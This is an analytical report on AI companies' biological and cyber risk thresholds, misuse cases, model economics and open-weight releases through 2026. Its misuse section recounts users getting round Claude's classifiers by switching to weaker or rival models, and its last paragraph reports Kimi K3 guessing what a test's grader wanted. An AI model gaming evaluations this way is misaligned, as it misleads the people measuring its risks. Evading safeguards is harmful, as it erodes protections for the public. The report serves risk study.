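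Anthropic's policy of February 2026 replaced the old CBRN levels with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1, like CBRN-3 before it, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 originally covered models that can significantly help stronger groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 with novel weapons. Anthropic treats these weapons as a separate threat in its risk reports.

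The newer policy does not specify in advance which test results would place a model over either threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, a developer should instead make "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. This allows Anthropic to weigh weak evidence sensibly, but gives outsiders less to check the company's decisions against.

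Anthropic soon had trouble applying the thresholds itself. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote of CB-1 that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold", but it kept the CB-1 protections on the model. Almost a year after applying the protections to Opus 4, Anthropic still could not say with confidence whether a much stronger model had passed its own threshold, which is close to an official answer on whether the biological line had really been crossed.

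CB-2 had the opposite problem. Anthropic wrote that the threshold's literal wording already covered Opus 4.7, as well as "many models", because they gave significant help to the actors it described. The company considered this reading too literal, said that Opus 4.7 did not pass the threshold, and expected to revise the text. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of changes to companies' terms, records the revision from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. A model now reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

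Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new text sets a higher bar than the plain meaning of the old one, because a model can give a team a great deal of help without replacing its best scientist. Anthropic raised the bar after its models had met the old wording. There was a good reason to rewrite the threshold, since one that most current models already meet is not much use. The change has little direct effect on publishing weights, because CB-1 already requires the safeguards that an open model cannot keep.

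Later decisions followed the same pattern. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It also concluded that the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. In an outside review, MCNAIR noted how much that second finding depended on labor-intensive evaluations. These are probably the most informative evaluations available for a threshold about replacing experts, but they are hard for others to repeat.

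Anthropic placed Opus 5 below its threshold for automated AI research as well, so for this company biology still came first. The comparison with cyberattacks means less because Anthropic had no cyber threshold for a model to cross. In its February 2026 policy, it also dropped its earlier statement that it was investigating one. Its Mythos Preview came out in April and completed a simulated network attack in six of ten attempts in a later evaluation. OpenAI did have a cyber threshold, and in April it treated GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two of ten attempts, as High for cyberattacks.

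### Google DeepMind's assessments

In August 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer reasoning, had reached the early alert for CBRN uplift 1. In November it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold, according to Anterola and colleagues.

In between, Google DeepMind had reworded the threshold. Since September 2025, a model has reached it only if, in the company's reference scenarios, it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Under this wording, a model could help a great deal with knowledge and still stay below the threshold if the practical stages kept the expected harm low.

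The three companies may not disagree much about the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both acted on doubt, and Google's finding that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold is compatible with the same uncertainty. So two of the three leading developers declared the threshold crossed in 2025 partly because they counted doubt as a crossing.

### The misuse cases of September 2026

Trials show what people can do with a model but not who tries to misuse one. Anthropic's threat report describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Unlike the ChatGPT users in The Wall Street Journal's report of that July, these users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. The account is Anthropic's own, and the company withheld the names of the institutions and countries involved.

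In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute modify the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and began using more permissive models from other developers for the biology requests that Claude would refuse.

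Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this on the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Anthropic had left Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 in May 2025, and this case somewhat supports that decision.

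The safeguards did not stop the other three. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins with plausible medical uses. Anthropic says the classifiers let most of this work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause catastrophe.

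None of the five people was a novice, so the cases are poor evidence about whether the lower threshold had been crossed. They are more relevant to CB-2 and to state programmes, which were never the main focus of the ASL-3 protections. The lack of novices might mean that the classifiers deter them, or only that Anthropic chose to describe its most notable cases. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

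Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. His description goes beyond what Anthropic claims to know about these scientists.

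Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. This would rule out open weights for any model with those capabilities, and it suits a company that sells only closed models. The cases support part of the argument. The requests often looked like normal science, and investigators were frequently worried by the institution behind them or the effort to hide it, which a developer can see only if it runs the model. But the operator who redirected refused requests to other models also showed that safeguards on one company's models have a limited effect. The refusals set those scientists back only by the difference between Claude and the best model that would still answer them.

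## What the models were worth economically, 2025 to late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI put biological safeguards around Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 because the models might help a novice cause biological harm. Economic evidence, such as how much work the models did, what customers paid for them, and how far ahead of its rivals each owner was, can show whether they also mattered for power at that time. The evidence that the 2025 models did is modest. Revenue then grew so fast that their successors need a separate judgement.

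### What the 2025 models did at work

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomised trial of AI use in real programming work. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in mature software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

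The trial ran from February to June 2025, and its main models were released before Opus 4, so it is only indirect evidence about the models with safeguards. It is stronger evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, which matters because companies and researchers have since relied on surveys.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by late 2025, but in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) it calls the data an unreliable signal. The developers and tasks that AI would help most may have been missing from the experiment, because any task a developer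 submitted could be randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Models looked better on *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experts compared the models' work with a professional's and found that the best models were approaching the professionals in quality. Claude Opus 4.1, the August update of Opus 4, scored highest, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better.

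That same autumn, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published a test with nearly the opposite result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI agents could complete whole freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

METR's time horizons help explain how both results could be true. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. At 80% reliability, its horizon was only 25 minutes, and Claude Opus 4's was 20 minutes.

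### Why near-parity on a test was worth so little

A customer who cannot trust a model's output has to check it. Suppose a task takes h minutes by hand, checking the model's attempt takes c minutes, and the attempt is good with probability p. If the customer redoes every failure from scratch, the expected time with the model is c + (1 − p)h, so the model saves time only if p is greater than c/h.

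A two-hour task is close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. If checking takes 30 minutes, the expected time is 30 + 60 = 90 minutes, which saves a quarter of the time. If checking takes an hour, the expected time is 120 minutes and the model saves nothing. The developers in METR's trial knew their projects well, which kept h low, and working to a mature project's standards tends to raise c. A model could therefore write good code quite often and still slow them down.

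Tests of single tasks mostly leave this cost out. GDPval compares a model's finished product with a professional's, so a model whose work is as good half the time appears to match the professional. A freelance client needs every part of a long project to work, and nobody has divided the project into well-specified tasks beforehand. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed how much time and money the models might save when paired with human oversight, which is a more cautious claim than saying they could replace the professional.

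Even a model that saves its users a lot of time may earn its owner little, because competition limits the price. Frontier models had plenty of competition in 2025. OpenAI's o3 came out a month before Opus 4 and had the same 80% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon in August was less than half an hour longer than that of its best closed rival, xAI's Grok 4, which had reached 1 hour 50 minutes in July. Open-weight models were further behind.

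### Revenue in 2025

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing contains the best figures. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives Anthropic's revenue as $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. The first half of 2025 accounted for $1.16 billion of that year's revenue. Its operating loss in 2025 was $8.06 billion, so the company spent about $2.75 for every dollar of revenue. By September 2025, just over 950 customers had each brought in $100,000 or more over the previous twelve months.

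Anthropic's annual revenue rose twelvefold, which arguably changed its standing as a company. Most of the money came after Anthropic had applied its safeguards to Opus 4 in May, and it came from a whole family of models, including Sonnet 4, which did not have those safeguards. OpenAI was still ahead, with nearly three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*.

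OpenAI's larger revenue is not good evidence that GPT-5 was power-relevant either. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $13 billion in August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out. OpenAI had therefore already become first in the market with earlier models.

On these figures, neither Opus 4 nor GPT-5 was power-relevant when its developer designated it, and neither was close to giving its owner a decisive advantage. The claim that they were not power-relevant is less certain for the end of 2025, by which time Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $9 billion within a year.

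### Revenue in 2026

Most headlines about AI revenue use a run rate, which takes sales over a recent period and projects them over a year. When a company is growing fast, its run rate is higher than its revenue for the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, about twice its revenue for that year. The figures also often come from unnamed sources, and the two companies count revenue differently.

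In September 2026 several outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected this to $50 billion. According to Mills, the higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales.

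Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* gives a different explanation, that investors combined a $40 billion baseline from August with the 70% revenue growth they had heard about. The $70 billion figure is a fair basis for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic if Mills is right, but it may only be a misunderstanding if Business Today is right.

Quarterly revenue is more reliable. Anthropic's figures below come from its filing, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI was still private, and its figures come from unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. The second-quarter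 revenues are calculated from reported growth rates.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | About $11.5 billion | About $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Latest reported run rate | $65 billion (end of July) | $50 billion (end of November) |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | About $895 billion | About $750 billion |

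Anthropic had about a third of OpenAI's revenue in 2025 but had overtaken it by the second quarter of 2026. The difference in accounting probably does not explain Anthropic's lead. If Mills is right about the $70 billion, restating OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method multiplies it by 1.4, to about $9.4 billion for the second quarter and $14 billion for the third. Both are still below Anthropic's figures.

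Profits are much less impressive. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss in the third. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic told investors of an 11% operating margin for the third quarter, but that figure is adjusted, and Mills notes that the second-quarter profit excluded share-based pay. The net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year makes the business look worse than it was, because most of it is an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value.

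Anthropic's customer base had grown too. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each generated at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months, and they included more than half of the Fortune 500, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*. Five customers still accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so losing one or two would noticeably reduce it.

Anthropic went public in November and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the offer price the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, not counting shares it may still issue. That valuation reflects what investors hope Anthropic will earn later, so it is poor evidence of an advantage in 2026. The cash is better evidence, because Anthropic can buy computing power with it.

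### Whether the models speed up their owners' research

If a model helps its owner build the next model sooner, a small lead could grow into a large one. Anthropic and OpenAI both say AI is speeding up their research, and through most of 2026 the figures on this speedup came from the companies themselves.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Epoch AI cautions in its own study of coding agents that, without AI, engineers would have built less or built something else rather than written the same code slowly. Dividing output with AI by output without it therefore overstates the gain.

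Anthropic said in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

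METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how fast the company's models improved before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

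METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times the old one. So METR's central estimate does not flatly contradict what Anthropic wrote in August, though it is much less reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

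The factor of two is an uncertain estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. However, the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds progress further.

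Outsiders cannot resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports him saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could copy its methods if they knew them, which suggests that any lead depends partly on secrecy.

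Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and its 2025 trial shows why. Even if each researcher writes code faster, the company may still have to wait as long for experiments to finish.

### Longer tasks, but not better judgement

METR had to add longer tasks to its test suite in 2026 because the existing ones had become too short to measure what the models could do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The year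 before, GPT-5 could finish tasks that take a person just over two hours.

The new suite also includes work that needs judgement, and the models did badly on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, and nobody knows how far the resulting gains carry over to choosing a research direction.

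In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam compares the length of tasks that models can complete on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the models handle far shorter tasks in real work. The length of OpenAI's own tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. He thinks the gap between benchmark and workplace performance is widening.

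Naam's evidence and METR's assessment concern different companies, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published less. METR measured how fast models improve on well-defined tasks, a rate that could double even if performance on messy research tasks hardly improved. Naam's measure is more relevant to the question of power, because an owner benefits from completed research, not benchmark scores. But Anthropic's researchers already use the models as assistants, and an assistant can speed up a project without being able to finish it alone. Naam's findings are therefore a strong objection to forecasts of imminent full automation, but a weaker one to the claim that AI now noticeably speeds up its owners' research.

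The clearest sign of the models' strategic importance was OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to treat GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the decision came more than a year after the company's first High designation in biology. The 2025 text of OpenAI's framework reserves the Critical level for abilities such as finding and exploiting serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A state could use that ability against other states, so the designation matters for state power as well as for misuse.

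### Value to users, income to owners and a lead over rivals

Large figures for revenue and productivity are not evidence of dominance. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR doubts that the gains were this large, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates. Even if the answers are right, the gain goes first to the users and their employers. If every firm in an industry buys the same model, none of them gets ahead of the others.

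The owner captures part of that value and passes much of it on. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 in the third quarter for each dollar it spent on compute, so about 59 cents of every dollar earned went on compute. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026 to win customers back, which moved value from the owner to the user. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI took 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups. That revenue is highly concentrated, but the two companies compete hard with each other, and a count of start-ups leaves out Google.

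An advantage here means a lead over rivals, and leads in 2026 were short. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter, about as fast as Anthropic's, after a successful launch of GPT-6. Its run rate then stayed at $50 billion through October and November, nearly 20% below plan, largely because customers did not like GPT-6.2. OpenAI did not have a decisive advantage, since it lost momentum over one disappointing model.

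The leading models were close in capability. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a widely used index of model intelligence in November, but only at its maximum setting. One setting lower, the leading models were tied at 62. On most of OpenAI's own charts, its models had top scores similar to Anthropic's and reached any given score at a much lower price.

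Faster research could still open a gap. Suppose two companies start level and one improves at 1.9 times the old pace. If its rival stays at the old pace, after a year the first company leads by 0.9 years of progress at the old pace, and the rival needs about 11 months to catch up to where the first company was. If the rival improves at 1.4 times the old pace, the lead is 0.5 years and the rival needs about four months. If both improve at 1.9 times the old pace, neither leads. The rival's rates are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI or Google has measured those companies' actual rates as closely as METR measured Anthropic's.

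### When the models became power-relevant

The best date for when the models became power-relevant is the second quarter of 2026. By then Anthropic was earning enough from its models to change the ranking of firms in the industry, which is one sign of power-relevance, and its researchers were producing several times as much code as before. Late 2025 is also reasonable if a ninefold rise in run rate counts as a change in a company's standing. If independent confirmation that AI speeds up its owner's research is required, the date is November 2026, when METR made its assessment.

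Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 therefore came under biological safeguards roughly three to four quarters before models of their kind became power-relevant. Their successors already mattered for their developers' positions when they were restricted. Anthropic, for example, kept its biological protections on Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and released Claude Opus 5 under them that July.

No model had given its owner a decisive advantage by December 2026. This is the more secure of the two judgements, because such an advantage would require a lead that lasts through several generations of rival models, and customers could still switch between products of similar quality. The main doubt is about unreleased models. METR's estimate for Anthropic includes three that the company finished training between July and October and had not released, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI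 in 2027*, another commentary by Mowshowitz, argues that progress looks much less accelerated if one counts only public models. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the following twelve months, though it had little confidence in that finding. If one company's internal models move ahead of its rivals' while its public ones stay level, the lead will appear in revenue and public benchmarks only after a delay.

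## 2026: open-weight models reach the level that had triggered safeguards

On 16 June 2026 Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, published the weights of GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded and tested the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. OpenAI had already treated an earlier model, GPT-5, as High capability in biology in August 2025. By the summer of 2026, anyone with enough hardware could download and run a model that was generally more capable than one OpenAI had released with biological safeguards.

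Outsiders have measured open models' biological capability much less thoroughly than their hacking ability. Hacking was also the reason Chinese companies gave when they delayed or weakened an open release in 2026.

### Who held weights back, and on what grounds

The table lists some of the main releases from August 2025 onwards. It leaves out others, such as Xiaomi's MiMo models and those of the French company Mistral.

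| Date | Model (developer) | Weights | Main assessment or stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | Open | OpenAI judged the larger model below High in biology, even after further training |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | High in biology, as a precaution |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Open | The most capable Chinese model at its release, according to CAISI |
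| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (DeepSeek) | Open | Above GPT-5 on many reasoning tests, according to Zhang |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | Open | Leading scores for searching and browsing, according to Zhang |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark (Meta) | Closed | Meta's most capable model at the time |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Closed | Protections for the lower biological threshold, as a precaution |
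| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Open | Z.ai reported no results on safeguards, according to CAISI |
| By July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Open | Close to GLM-5.2 on CAISI's science and mathematics tests |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Open, with weights due by 27 July | British and American government institutes tested its hacking ability |
| 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Open, after a two-week delay | Risk of cyberattacks |
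| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | Critical for cyberattacks |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Open, with weights planned by 4 November | Moonshot reduced its hacking ability |

Of these releases, only gpt-oss clearly depended on a biological test, and OpenAI concluded that the model was below the threshold. The closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic are weaker evidence, since both companies sell access to them.

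Meta is harder to classify. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, Sophie's blog post about American policy on open models and biology, notes that even Meta, the strongest advocate of open release, had made its most capable model proprietary, but quotes no explanation from the company. Meta may have had commercial reasons, safety reasons or both, so the change alone is not evidence that it closed Muse Spark because of the biological threshold. Meta still released a later model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights.

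Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation and that Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a permissive licence. A two-week delay gives defenders a little time to find and repair security flaws, but it would do much less against biological misuse, because nobody can prepare hospitals or vaccines that quickly.

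Moonshot made a more lasting change to Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping its general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, while a similar version without the changes scored 90.5%. It still scored higher than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures. The report mentions no biological reason for the changes.

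Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit rises whenever a closed developer releases a stronger hacking model, so Moonshot can then publish a stronger one too. A similar rule for biology would let a company publish any model that was no better than the best closed one, even if the closed one is safe to offer only because of its classifiers and monitoring.

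Open developers also have commercial reasons to publish their weights. Z.ai sells access to its models through its own API, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on GLM-5.2, reports that customers could get coding and agentic abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost. Publishing its best weights evidently did not deter investors. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, about 1/44 of Anthropic's, but CAISI notes that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its January 2026 stock market listing to $65 billion by mid-July.

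The biological threshold therefore restrained OpenAI's open releases, and perhaps those of Google DeepMind, which also publishes some weights and has its own threshold. It did not visibly restrain Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek. Z.ai endorsed the framework that recommends a lower threshold for open models in November 2026, but by then GLM-5.2 had been available for five months.

### What outsiders measured in biology

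Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, said in a RAND interview that her team had evaluated several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The team also found that removing the safeguards from published weights was cheap and easy.

An attacker using these models would still face the practical obstacles, so Guerra did not conclude that the models make an attack easy. She also said that testing the risk from end to end is very hard, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of particular abilities. In August she told Axios that the "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

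Her two statements are compatible. An open model can match closed models that their developers treat as above the lower threshold, while all of them stay below the higher thresholds for novel weapons. Many of the practical obstacles Guerra describes apply equally to users of closed models, so they are weak evidence about how open and closed models differ.

SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber benchmark on it. The comparison of hacking ability is therefore less certain than the comparison of refusals, because a refusal does not show whether the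 model could have done the task.

CAISI's results on refusals were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but never refused when CAISI asked it to develop an exploit. In biology it answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models, though far more than the American ones, and its answers contained more detail. CAISI's and SaferAI's results probably differ because their requests were different. A model trained to recognise malicious wording may still do the same work if the request looks like an ordinary technical task.

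CAISI's biology test measures whether a model complies and how much relevant detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct, so a detailed wrong answer scores well. The test shows how willing GLM-5.2 is to discuss sensitive biology. It is seriously limited as evidence about the threshold because it does not measure how much the model could help.

Because users can remove an open model's refusals, its developer needs to test a version without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Few developers have done so in a way that outsiders consider adequate. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluation practices suited to the risks of open weights and reviews 37 families of models released from January 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's main criteria, and most met none. Because the review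 covered how the models were tested, it does not show how many of the families are dangerous.

No published test of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 resembles Anthropic's planning trial, so it remains unproven that open models help novices enough to cross the biological-risk threshold. The same was true of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, but their developers treated them as over the threshold as a precaution. By that standard, an open model that matches GPT-5 in biology should also count as over the threshold, since there would be no better grounds for ruling that out.

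Open models also needed little improvement to reach the level that OpenAI had treated as High, because gpt-oss with extra training was already close to it.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 attracted more attention than any other open model of 2026, and governments reacted strongly to it. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. In October, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* described it as Moonshot's most powerful open-weight model. Moonshot acknowledged K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but claimed it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

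Government testers looked only at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in browser software into a working exploit. The second is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
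|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks where the model could run any code it chose | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

K3 was well behind the best closed models but clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier. K3's one complete attack is significant because GPT-5.5, which OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks, did little better, succeeding in only two of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 was still better at developing exploits, scoring 40.7% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. The simulated network had no active defenders and was built with a path for the attacker to find, so K3's success does not mean it could break into a well-run company.

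Open models were therefore approaching the cyber threshold around the time they passed the biological capability level that had triggered safeguards in 2025. This makes it harder to attribute any later decision to withhold weights solely to biological risk.

No government agency has published a biology test of K3. The best available evidence is *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data. It found that K3 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of LatchBio's tests, which cover drug research and the analysis of large biological datasets. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 nine months after Opus 4. Skill at ordinary research does not translate directly into helping a novice make a biological weapon, but much of the underlying knowledge is the same.

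LatchBio also noticed that, in the 2,544 runs it recorded, K3 kept referring to a "grader", even when there was none, and put a lot of effort into guessing which answer the test's writer wanted. A model that does this may do better on tests than in real work. If so, K3's biological ability is lower than the comparison with Opus 4.6 suggests.

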